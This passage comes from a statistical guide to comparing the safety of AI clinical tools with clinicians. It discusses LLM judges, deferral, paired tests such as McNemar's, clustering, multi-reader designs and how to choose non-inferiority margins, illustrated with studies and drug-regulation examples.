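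The judges in the two studies had different tasks. NOHARM's grader decides whether an answer fully includes, partly includes or omits a particular action, such as ordering a urine test. Human experts have already decided how harmful it would be to leave that action out. Chen and colleagues' judge had to decide for itself how much harm a decision could do, using guidance that physicians had written for each disease. The kappa of 0.804 for NOHARM's grader, which gives partial credit for near misses, is good evidence that a language model can read a treatment plan about as reliably as a physician can, but it doesn't show that one can judge harm.

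People find judging harm difficult too. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues asked ten annotators with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 errors. The annotators agreed little on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (multi-rater kappa 0.16). For the main audit, three annotators rated each decision, the researchers took the middle score, and a senior physician settled the widest disagreements. This produces a usable reference standard, but a different panel might have set the 23.5% higher or lower. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a safety rate as "a claim about a stated standard".

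A poor judge can distort a comparison even if it treats both sides equally. Suppose a judge with the error rates above graded the running example, flagging 72% of unsafe decisions and 43% of safe ones. It would call about 447 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unsafe, and about 443 of the tool's. The measured difference would be about 4 decisions instead of the true 15, and random variation could easily hide a real safety advantage.

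### Blinding and bias towards one side's style

The distortion is worse if the judge is harsher on one side than the other. In the same example, suppose the judge wrongly flags 45% of the tool's safe decisions but still only 43% of the clinicians'. The tool will then seem to make about 15 more unsafe decisions than the clinicians, when it actually makes 15 fewer.

Blinding hides information that could sway the judge. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the automated judge and the human raters didn't know which system had made a decision and didn't see evidence that arrived later. They did know the patient's final diagnosis, because it helped them recognise dangers that a system had missed. This creates a risk of hindsight bias, in which a reasonable decision looks careless to someone who knows how the case turned out. Chen and colleagues therefore told the automated judge to use only the evidence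 available at the time and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support.

An answer's style can affect its grade even when the author's name is hidden. A language model can write out every test and precaution in seconds, while a busy doctor may write "treat as simple urinary infection" and assume that the reader knows what this involves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may count an action as omitted when the answer implies it but doesn't state it. If doctors leave more unsaid than models do, this will make doctors look less safe than they are. But a grader that gave credit for every implied action would miss cases where the doctor had really forgotten one.

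Wu and colleagues reduced one source of bias by giving the physicians in the newer study nearly the same instructions as the models. Researchers could also put all answers in the same format before grading, and report the judge's agreement with experts separately for human and machine answers. A single kappa for all answers can obscure the fact that a judge grades one group unfairly.

### Deferral

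A system can also appear safer by making fewer decisions. If it refers every difficult case to a clinician and the study counts only the system's own decisions, its record will look excellent regardless of what happens to the referred patients.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how language models use this option. They revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the information about each of 50 synthetic patients, which gave 200 situations. In each one, a model could diagnose, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. If it asked, it then had to diagnose or defer. One model, Qwen, was also tested on the same situations with only two choices, diagnose or abstain. The counts below are derived from the changes that Yang and Wu report.

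| Qwen's results | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Wrong diagnoses as a share of all situations | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses as a share of diagnoses made | 23.4% | 27.8% |

With three choices, Qwen looks slightly safer if wrong diagnoses are counted as a share of all situations, but less safe if they are counted as a share of the diagnoses it made. Wrong diagnoses fell from 32 to 30, which is well within chance, but correct diagnoses fell by 27, which is not.

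Yang and Wu say that the extra choices "rescued" 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, meaning that Qwen now either deferred or got the diagnosis right. The totals imply that 13 of the 14 were deferrals. Qwen also no longer reached 43 of the 105 diagnoses it had got right before. Whether the 13 deferrals helped anyone depends on what a clinician would have done next, which the synthetic data don't show. Yang and Wu therefore treat deferral as the absence of a decision rather than as a correct one, and warn that inappropriate deferral could delay care.

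NOHARM handles this better in one respect, because its experts rated referrals like any other action. Sending someone with a simple urinary infection to the emergency room counts as an error.

A fair comparison has to include what happens after the system defers. If it defers a share d of its cases, then

overall harm rate = (1 − d) × harm rate when it decides + d × harm rate after it defers

Suppose clinicians handle every case themselves and harm 4% of patients. A tool defers 20% of the same cases and harms 2% of the patients it handles itself, half the clinicians' rate. If the deferred patients wait weeks for an appointment and 15% of them come to harm, the tool's overall rate is 4.6%, which is worse than the clinicians'. If the deferred patients see a specialist the same day and 5% of them come to harm, the overall rate is 2.6%.

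## Paired and independent comparisons

In the running example, the tool made 15 fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. Whether chance could explain that gap depends partly on whether both sides decided the same cases. Here both decided the same 1,000 cases, so the comparison is paired. If the tool had decided 1,000 cases and the clinicians 1,000 others, the comparison would be independent, and the same two rates would be weaker evidence of a difference.

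Some cases are harder than others. In an independent comparison, one side may happen to get more of the hard ones, which raises its harm rate even if its decisions are just as good as the other side's. A paired comparison avoids this problem because both sides get the same cases.

When an analyst subtracts the tool's total of unsafe cases from the clinicians', the 20 cases that both handled unsafely cancel, and the 915 that both handled safely add nothing to either total. The difference comes entirely from the 65 discordant pairs, the cases that only one side handled safely.

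The other 935 cases still affect the difference in percentage points. If the hospital added 9,000 easy cases that both sides handled safely, the tool would still be 15 decisions ahead, and the evidence that it is safer would be just as strong. But its advantage would shrink from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15.

### McNemar's test

If the two sides are equally safe, each discordant pair is as likely to go against one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split would be in that case. Write b for the number of cases that only the clinicians handled unsafely and c for the number that only the tool did. Then

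z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 25) / √65 = 1.86

A z of 1.86 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.063, just short of significance.

This version of the test uses a normal curve to approximate the coin tosses, which can be inaccurate when there are few discordant pairs. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the problem only afterwards and one had it only before. The chance of one head or none in eight tosses is 9/256, or 3.5%, and doubling it to allow for a split in either direction gives an exact p-value of 0.070. The approximate version gives 0.034, so the result is significant at the 5% level only in the approximate version.

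The exact test is too cautious. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version would give a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. The exact test's false positive rate averaged only 2.0%, instead of the intended 5%, and it was worse at detecting real differences. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5%. In the running example, the exact p-value is 0.082 and the mid-p value is 0.064.

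### The running example analysed both ways

A confidence interval also shows how large the difference could be. To calculate one for paired data, give each case a score of −1 if only the clinicians handled it unsafely, +1 if only the tool did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the tool's rate minus the clinicians' rate:

difference = (25 − 40) / 1,000 = −1.5 percentage points

The standard error, which measures how much this average would vary from one sample of cases to another, is

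√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(65 − 0.225) / 1,000 = 0.80 percentage points

where n is the number of cases. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference, so it runs from about −3.1 to +0.1.

An analyst who wrongly treated the data as two independent samples would use only the two overall rates:

√[0.060 × 0.940 / 1,000 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 1,000] = 1.00 percentage point

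The interval would then run from about −3.5 to +0.5, and the p-value would be about 0.13. Both intervals include zero, so neither analysis establishes superiority, but the paired one comes much closer with the same decisions. An independent comparison would need about 1,530 patients in each group to be as precise as the paired one.

### When pairing gains little

Pairing helps more when the AI system and the human practitioners fail in the same cases. In the table, their failure rates stay at 6.0% and 4.5%, and only the number of cases that both handled unsafely changes.

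| Both unsafe | Only clinicians unsafe | Only tool unsafe | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 42 | −3.4 to +0.4 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 | −3.1 to +0.1 |
| 35 | 25 | 10 | −2.7 to −0.3 |
| 45 | 15 | 0 | −2.3 to −0.7 |

If the clinicians' and the tool's failures were unrelated, both would fail in about 6.0% × 4.5% of the cases, or roughly three in 1,000, and pairing would barely narrow the interval. If each side tended to succeed where the other failed, the paired interval would be wider than the independent one, though still the correct one to use. If the clinicians failed in every case that the tool did and in 15 more, the tool's advantage would be clear. Readers cannot distinguish these situations from the two failure rates alone, so a study should publish the number of cases in which both failed, only the clinicians failed, only the tool failed, and neither failed.

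Han, Chan and colleagues found very little overlap in *MedConceal* (2026), a test of how well clinicians and language models deal with worries that patients hide. Each of 300 simulated patients had a concern, such as cost or fear of a treatment, that they would reveal only if asked good questions. In one of the two tasks, the clinician or model had to bring out the main concern and address it well enough to satisfy the simulator's rules. The researchers recruited 159 clinicians and tested five models on the same cases. The table shows the success rates of the clinicians and the two strongest models.

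| | Limit of 8 turns | Limit of 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| Doctor-R1 | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| Clinicians (average of 8.2 turns) | 42.7% | 42.7% |

With models limited to eight turns, the clinicians led the best model by 13 percentage points (95% interval 6.0 to 20.3). Han and colleagues tested this difference with the exact McNemar test. The clinicians also brought out the hidden concern more often, by about 17 points (10.0 to 24.7). For measures that weren't yes or no, Han and colleagues used paired permutation tests, which randomly swap the human and AI results within each case many times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one.

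The clinicians had no reliable advantage once the models could use 20 turns. They still brought out the concern in 48.7% of cases, compared with 43.7% for Doctor-R1, a model trained to question patients, but the interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +12.7 points. The clinicians and Doctor-R1 succeeded equally often. Both succeeded in 63 cases, only the clinicians in 65, only Doctor-R1 in 65, and neither in 107.

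Doctor-R1 and the clinicians each succeeded in 128 of the 300 cases. By chance alone, both would have succeeded in about 55 of the same cases, not far below the actual 63. The paired interval for the difference is therefore about ±7.4 points, barely narrower than the ±7.9 from an independent analysis. Despite the tie, either side could be several points better. The two sides also differed in method, which the equal totals do not show. In the cases where only the clinicians succeeded, Doctor-R1 spent 89% of its turns on reassurance or instructions and less than 1% on probing for the patient's concern.

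The eight-turn comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models. Han and colleagues chose that limit to match the clinicians' average, but individual clinicians could continue longer, and the clinicians' success rate rose from 39.3% at turn 12 to 42.7% by the end. The 20-turn limit favored the models by letting them talk for much longer than most of the clinicians did. Which limit better matches a real clinic depends on how much time a patient and a clinician have.

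### Clustering

The formulas so far treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. In most studies, though, the same clinician handles several cases, and a careless clinician will tend to be careless in many of them. This tendency of related results to resemble one another is called clustering, and it means that 1,000 decisions contain less information than they seem to. The design effect measures how much less:

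design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases per clinician and r is the correlation between the results of two cases handled by the same clinician. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose ten clinicians read 100 different cases each and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 cases give about as much information as 168 independent ones. If the clinicians' rate of unsafe decisions is 6.0%, an analyst who ignores clustering will report an interval of 4.5% to 7.5%, but the correct interval is about 2.4% to 9.6%.

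Recruiting more clinicians helps much more than giving each clinician more cases. With ten clinicians and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same clinician, even an unlimited number of cases would be worth no more than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent ones. With 100 clinicians and ten cases each, the 1,000 decisions would be worth about 690 independent cases.

Results can also cluster by patient or case. For example, NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. The design effect is therefore between 6 and 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases.

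A study of voice disorders shows how much clustering can matter in a paired comparison. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 clinicians to classify 25 patients each from voice recordings and basic information. One to two weeks later, the clinicians reviewed their answers with an AI system's assessment in front of them. Of the 800 answers, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, an improvement of 7.0 percentage points. (Because the review always came second, some of the improvement may be due to having another look.)

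The paired formula above would give an interval of 4.1 to 9.9 points. Hou and colleagues allowed for clustering by both clinician and patient and got an interval twice as wide, 1.7 to 13.5. The 800 pairs therefore carried about as much information as 190 independent pairs. One likely reason is that a typical patient was seen by four clinicians, who all received the same AI assessment. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the assessment was right and fell by 8.7 when it was wrong, so clinicians who saw the same patient tended to improve or get worse together.

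### These clinicians or clinicians in general

The paired interval for the running example, −3.1 to +0.1, compares the tool with the particular clinicians in the study. It accounts for variation between cases but not between clinicians. That is enough for a hospital that wants to know whether the tool is safer than its own staff, but not for a developer who claims that the tool is safer than clinicians in general.

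For the broader claim, each clinician counts as one observation. In the earlier breakdown of the running example, five clinicians had 200 cases each and made 6, 8, 10, 14 and 22 unsafe decisions. If the tool made nine in each set, its rate minus theirs was +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −6.5 percentage points. The average difference is still −1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 3.16, so the standard error of the average is 3.16 / √5, or 1.41. With only five clinicians, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, from about −5.4 to +2.4. The same data nearly showed that the tool is safer than these five clinicians, but they are weak evidence of how it compares with clinicians in general.

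An analysis treats clinicians as "fixed" if its conclusions concern only the people in the study, and as "random" if it regards them as a sample from a larger group. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four clinicians, preferably more, for a conclusion about clinicians in general. The clinicians must also be representative of the larger group. Ten volunteers from one teaching hospital don't represent a country's doctors, and calculating the interval carefully doesn't correct for that.

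### Multi-reader, multi-case studies

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often need to compare two kinds of scan using a few readers and a limited set of patients. Usually, every reader interprets every case with both kinds of scan. *Multi-reader, multi-case analysis* then accounts for chance variation in both the readers and the cases. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes typical studies as having four to ten radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased patients and a similar number of healthy ones.

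These studies often measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it isn't a harm rate, but the same methods work for yes-or-no results at a single threshold.

The most common method, by Obuchowski and Rockette, divides each reader's measured performance into parts:

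performance of reader j with test i = μ + τ<sub>i</sub> + R<sub>j</sub> + (τR)<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

The overall average is μ, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the effect of the test, which the researchers want to estimate. R<sub>j</sub> is how good the reader is in general, and (τR)<sub>ij</sub> is how much more or less that reader benefits from the test than others do. ε<sub>ij</sub> is error, including chance differences in which cases are in the study. Since everyone reads the same cases, these errors are correlated. The method estimates the correlations separately for one reader using two tests, two readers using the same test, and two readers using different tests. One way is to leave out each case in turn and see how all the results change.

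Hillis and Schartz used data from five radiologists looking for tears in the aorta to plan a larger study. With five readers, the study would need 126 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 if its conclusion applied only to those readers, and 213 if it applied to readers in general. For the general conclusion, a study with eight readers would need 134 cases, and with three readers even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

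The standard method suits a comparison of doctors with and without AI, because each doctor works under both conditions. When the AI system works alone, it is a single extra reader. Its score would have been different on other cases, and testing the radiologists' average against that score as a fixed target ignores this variation. *Standalone CAD*, a textbook chapter on software that detects disease in scans, accounts for it by subtracting the system's score from each radiologist's score on the same cases and applying the Obuchowski–Rockette method to the differences.

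The chapter includes an example from mammography with nine radiologists. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 20% of healthy patients, the radiologists correctly located 71% of cancers on average and the software located 59%. An analysis that allowed only for variation between radiologists gave an interval of 7.8 to 16 percentage points for the difference, with a p-value of 0.00015. Allowing for variation between cases as well widened the interval to 0.4 to 23 points and raised the p-value to 0.04, so the radiologists' lead remained significant, but only marginally.

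*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) reports a much larger comparison, in which an AI system and 68 radiologists from 12 countries looked for pancreatic cancer in CT scans from 391 patients. The system had an AUC of 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.94) and the radiologists averaged 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91). The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant (p = 0.001). Checking whether intervals overlap is a poor test in general, and it is especially misleading for paired data, because a harder set of scans would probably have lowered both scores.

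Reading every case is a lot of work for clinicians. *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (2024) proposes that only one reader review each image, both with and without AI. This takes a fraction of the work, but the proposed analysis treats the images as independent even though one dentist reads many of them. If dentists differ in how much AI helps them, the intervals will be too narrow for a conclusion about dentists in general. Hillis and Schartz describe how to allow for differences between readers when analysing the same design.

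### Bootstraps and mixed models

Many AI studies are less regular, with different clinicians seeing different cases. A bootstrap handles this by simulating repeats of the study. For a paired cluster bootstrap of two systems on NOHARM, a computer draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a case, it includes every version of that case and both systems' results on each version. It then calculates the difference between the systems and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the study involves a sample of clinicians, the computer must resample them too, as Hou and colleagues did.

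A mixed model describes the clustering with an equation instead. In its simplest form, it gives each clinician a skill level and each case a difficulty level, and estimates the effect of interest after allowing for both. It can also adjust for clinician characteristics such as specialty and experience. Wu and colleagues used a mixed model for their randomised study of AI assistance, in which each physician answered six cases.

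The simplest form lets clinicians differ in skill but assumes that the effect under study is the same for all of them. In a comparison between people and a system, this would mean assuming that the system has the same advantage over every clinician. That is implausible, and the resulting interval would usually be too narrow. Adding a "random slope" for each clinician removes the assumption, but with very few clinicians, no method can reliably estimate how much they vary. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points to recent Bayesian models for small groups of readers, which add prior assumptions about that variation. These assumptions can keep the estimates reasonable, but they don't provide the information that more clinicians would.

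### Variation between runs

Language models can give different answers to the same question. A tool that handled a case safely in the study might not do so if someone ran it again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Running the model k times per question and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by k. It doesn't change the data variance, so ten runs on 1,000 questions are not equivalent to one run on 10,000 questions.

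Pairing can substantially reduce the difference needed for a significant result, especially when each model's runs are averaged. On a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 percentage points for an independent analysis of single runs to find a significant difference. A paired analysis lowers this to 8 points, and a paired analysis of averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

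Those figures are for pairs of language models, which tend to get the same questions wrong. People and models may differ more in which questions they get wrong, and researchers can't average out a clinician's inconsistency by repeating a case, because the clinician will remember it. Averaging the tool's results could still help in the running example. If half the variance in those results came from inconsistency between runs, averaging ten runs would narrow the paired interval to about −2.8 to −0.2, assuming the difference stayed at −1.5. The average describes how often the tool is unsafe across many uses, but averaging doesn't make the tool safer for an individual patient, who gets the answer from one run.

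### When independent samples are right

Pairing is possible only if the AI system and the human practitioner can decide the same case without affecting each other. This is easy with written cases and scans, but a patient whom a clinician has treated can't go back and receive the AI system's treatment instead. Studies of patient outcomes therefore usually compare different people, ideally assigned at random. Driverless cars and human drivers also cover different miles, and analysts compare their crash rates using methods for counts of rare events.

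A doctor who has seen the AI system's advice on a case can't then give an unaided opinion on it, so researchers may have one group of doctors assess the cases with AI and another group assess the same cases without it. Using the aorta data, Hillis and Schartz estimate that two separate groups would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings in total, compared with eight readers and 2,144 readings if everyone worked under both conditions.

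The independent formula is correct for such studies if it also accounts for any clustering, but they need more data than paired studies. If the true rates were those in the running example, a paired study would need about 2,260 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result, while an independent study would need about 3,470 patients in each group.

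## Superiority, non-inferiority and the choice of margin

The paired interval in the running example runs from 3.1 percentage points in the tool's favour to 0.1 points against it, so the hospital can't say that the tool is safer than its clinicians. But if the tool answers in seconds and frees clinicians for other work, the hospital might still adopt it on good evidence that it isn't much worse. To get that evidence, the hospital must test a different hypothesis and decide how much extra harm would count as "much worse".

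### Two hypotheses and one interval

Let d be the system's harm rate minus the humans' harm rate, so that a negative d favours the system. In a superiority test, researchers try to reject the hypothesis that the system is no safer than the humans:

null hypothesis: d ≥ 0  
alternative: d < 0

In a non-inferiority test with margin M, they try to reject the hypothesis that the system is worse by M or more:

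null hypothesis: d ≥ M  
alternative: d < M

The second null hypothesis is that the system is unacceptably harmful, so a non-inferiority study with too little data will usually fail, as it should.

One 95% confidence interval for d is enough to test both superiority and non-inferiority. The system is superior if the interval's upper end is below zero, and non-inferior if it is below M. Each test uses only the upper end, so its chance of a false positive is 2.5%.

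Suppose the hospital set a margin of 0.3 percentage points before the study, meaning it would accept up to three extra unsafe decisions per 1,000 cases.

| Analysis | 95% interval for d (points) | Superior? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired (correct) | −3.08 to +0.08 | No | Yes |
| Independent (mistaken) | −3.45 to +0.45 | No | No |

The tool passes the non-inferiority test, but an analyst who forgot that both sides had decided the same cases would report that it failed.

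*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes five possible outcomes of such a study. The intervals below are invented, and the margin is 1 point.

| 95% interval for d (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.0 to −0.4 | Superior, and therefore also non-inferior |
| −1.2 to +0.6 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior |
| −0.8 to +1.6 | Neither shown |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | Non-inferior, and also more harmful |
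| +0.4 to +2.0 | More harmful, and not shown to be non-inferior |

In the fourth outcome, the system does more harm than the humans, but by less than the margin. Very large studies can readily produce this result because they can detect small differences. A finding of non-inferiority therefore can't justify calling the system "safer", since the same study can also show that it is less safe.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

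Suppose clinicians treat 100 patients and harm 5, while an AI system treats another 100 and harms 10. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to +12.3. The system harmed twice as many patients, and the data are compatible with about 12 more patients harmed per 100, but a report could truthfully say that the study found no significant difference in safety. The study is too small to show much about safety in either direction.

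A non-inferiority result doesn't show that the tool and the clinicians are equivalent. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −M and +M. The running example fails this test with a margin of 0.3 percentage points because the tool might be as much as 3.1 points safer. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that a successful non-inferiority study will rarely support calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". The hospital shouldn't announce that its tool is "as safe as our clinicians", but it can say that the tool makes, at worst, fewer than three more unsafe decisions per 1,000 cases than its clinicians do.

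### Preserving part of a known benefit

Non-inferiority trials became common in drug research because it is often unethical to give sick people a placebo when an effective drug exists. Researchers compare the new drug with the existing one instead, and use older trials to work out how much better the existing drug is than a placebo. The FDA calls this whole benefit M1. If the new drug is worse than the old one by less than M1, it is still better than a placebo. Since few patients would accept a drug that is barely better than a placebo, researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of benefit that is clinically acceptable.

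FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Older trials suggested that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a 95% interval whose lower end was 2.1 points. FDA cautiously used the lower figure as M1. It then decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's, and FDA approved the drug.

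This reasoning assumes that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in earlier trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. The trial also needs "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a real difference between treatments. If streptokinase had done nothing in the new trial, a useless drug could have matched it.

The method doesn't transfer easily to claims about safety, and FDA's guidance expressly gives no recommendations on using non-inferiority studies to evaluate a drug's safety. The method's calculation starts from whether a drug works at all. In the earlier example, 10% of patients come to harm without treatment and 2% if they see a doctor, so the doctor's benefit is 8 percentage points. An AI tool that preserved half of that benefit could count as non-inferior even though 6% of its patients came to harm, three times as many as with the doctor.

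This problem gets worse as the comparator gets better. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025) discusses cabotegravir, an injection that prevents an estimated 92.8% of HIV infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa. Under the usual rule of preserving half the effect, calculated on a logarithmic scale, a new drug would have to prevent 73.2%. Women taking a drug that just met this threshold would have about 3.7 times as many infections as women on cabotegravir.

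Olivas-Martinez and colleagues consider even that rule too strict for some purposes. Many women can't get the injection or don't keep taking it, so a less effective product that is cheaper or easier to use could still prevent many infections. They propose asking only whether the new drug would have prevented at least 30% of infections compared with a placebo, the standard earlier prevention trials used. That is sensible if the alternative is no protection. But for a woman who would otherwise get cabotegravir, a drug that only just met this standard would raise the risk of infection nearly tenfold, so calling it "non-inferior to cabotegravir" would badly mislead her.

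### Clinical judgement and the trade for speed or access

A margin for a safety claim should instead start from the amount of extra harm that people would accept, and why. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's drug regulator, covers "non-inferior safety" explicitly. It calls for a clinical justification of the margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives where clinical evidence is sparse. It also rejects the idea that preserving some fraction of a benefit is a clinical justification in itself, because a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. (Who should have the final say over a margin is a separate question, taken up under the strength of evidence.)

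People may reasonably accept a little more harm per patient in return for faster care or care for more people. For access, the size of the trade can be calculated. If a share w of a tool's users would otherwise have gone without care, the tool leaves total harm among its users no higher than before as long as

M ≤ w × (harm rate without care − harm rate with a doctor)

The break-even margin is the largest margin that access alone can justify. With the earlier rates of 10% and 2%, it is 2 points if a quarter of users would otherwise have had no care, and zero if everyone could have seen a doctor.

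The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer side effects, but the European draft doesn't let researchers widen the margin at the planning stage for an advantage they only expect. It advises them to make the advantage a separate outcome and demonstrate it. The European approach seems better suited to AI systems, because developers often promise time savings that depend on how clinicians use the product. Hospitals should at least check that waits have fallen if they accept extra risk in exchange for shorter ones.

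### Absolute and relative margins

How strict a fixed non-inferiority margin is depends on how often clinicians cause harm. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point. If clinicians harm 6% of patients, a system can pass while harming just under 7%, about a sixth more. If clinicians harm 0.5%, it can pass while harming just under 1.5%, almost three times as many.

A relative margin avoids this by limiting the ratio of the two harm rates. The table compares a 1-point margin with a 20% relative margin. The last column gives the approximate number of patients needed in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of passing, if the system is exactly as safe as the clinicians.

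| Clinicians' harm rate | Margin | Highest harm rate allowed | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 point | 7.0% | 8,900 |
| 6% | 20% | 7.2% | 7,400 |
| 0.5% | 1 point | 1.5% | 780 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.6% | 94,000 |

The least meaningful margin allows the cheapest study, so developers have an incentive to use absolute margins for rare harms. Readers therefore have reason to convert any absolute margin into a ratio.

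Absolute margins can also go out of date. FDA describes a hypothetical drug that always cuts treatment failures by a quarter. In an old study with sicker patients, it lowered failures from 80% to 60%, which would suggest an M1 of 20 points. If modern patients do better and the drug now lowers failures from 20% to 15%, that margin is four times the drug's benefit. Death rates after heart attacks were also falling, so FDA switched to relative margins for later clot-dissolving drugs. For tenecteplase, one of these drugs, the death rate could be at most 14% higher than with the existing drug. The trial's upper confidence limit for the increase was 10.4%, and FDA approved the drug.

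Relative margins have the opposite weakness, because they can be too loose when harm is common and too strict when it is rare. If clinicians harm 40% of patients in a very risky procedure, a 20% relative margin allows 8 more injuries per 100 patients. When harm is extremely rare, a study could need millions of patients to rule out a 20% increase that hardly anyone would care about. A study can report both absolute and relative differences and set a limit on each. In the running example, the tool's rate of unsafe decisions is 0.75 times the clinicians', with a paired 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.02. The upper end corresponds to 2% more unsafe decisions than the clinicians make, or 0.08 percentage points.

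### Ruling out a stated excess of harm

Drug regulation has a closer precedent for safety claims than its rules on effectiveness. Responding to concern that some diabetes drugs might cause heart attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set numerical limits in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies had to compare the rate of serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients who took the new drug and patients who didn't.

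| Upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more data, usually from a large safety trial, before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA may approve the drug, but the company must generally run a further trial to get the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further cardiovascular trial |

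FDA also considered the estimated ratio, noting that 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. If the upper end were just below 1.8, the lower end would be about 1.25, so the drug would have passed the limit while demonstrably raising the risk.

The limits differ greatly in how much evidence they demand. For two equal groups and a fairly rare harm, the total number of harmful events needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio R, if the true ratio is 1, is roughly

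events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

This gives about 91 events for a limit of 1.8 and 456 for a limit of 1.3. Testing the first limit before approval was therefore feasible, and FDA could leave the more expensive test of the second until patients were already using the drug. The drawback was that patients might for some years take a drug that raised their risk by more than 30%.

According to *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, none of the resulting trials found an increased risk of the main kinds of cardiovascular event. Although companies had run the trials to exclude harm, some found a lower risk, and FDA later approved drugs such as empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular deaths. In 2020 FDA issued a draft to replace the 2008 rules.

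### How a worse system can pass

Careless work in a study usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller, which makes superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme example of a trial so badly run that half the patients in each group receive the wrong treatment. The two groups will then do about equally well, however different the treatments are, and the new treatment will probably be found non-inferior. Something similar would happen in a trial of an AI system if many doctors in the control group privately consulted a chatbot.

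Unreliable grading has the same effect. The automated judge described earlier would shrink any true difference to about 29% of its size. A system that made 3 more unsafe decisions per 100 than clinicians would seem to make only 0.9 more, and a large enough study would find it non-inferior with a 1-point margin.

Easy cases can also hide a difference. If the running example is reversed, the tool makes 75 unsafe decisions in 1,000 cases, 15 more than the clinicians. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +3.1 points, and the tool fails a 1-point margin. If the hospital adds the 9,000 easy cases described earlier, the interval shrinks to between about 0 and +0.3 points, and the tool passes easily, although its decisions are no safer than before. A relative margin would avoid this problem, because the tool's rate of unsafe decisions is still 25% higher than the clinicians'.

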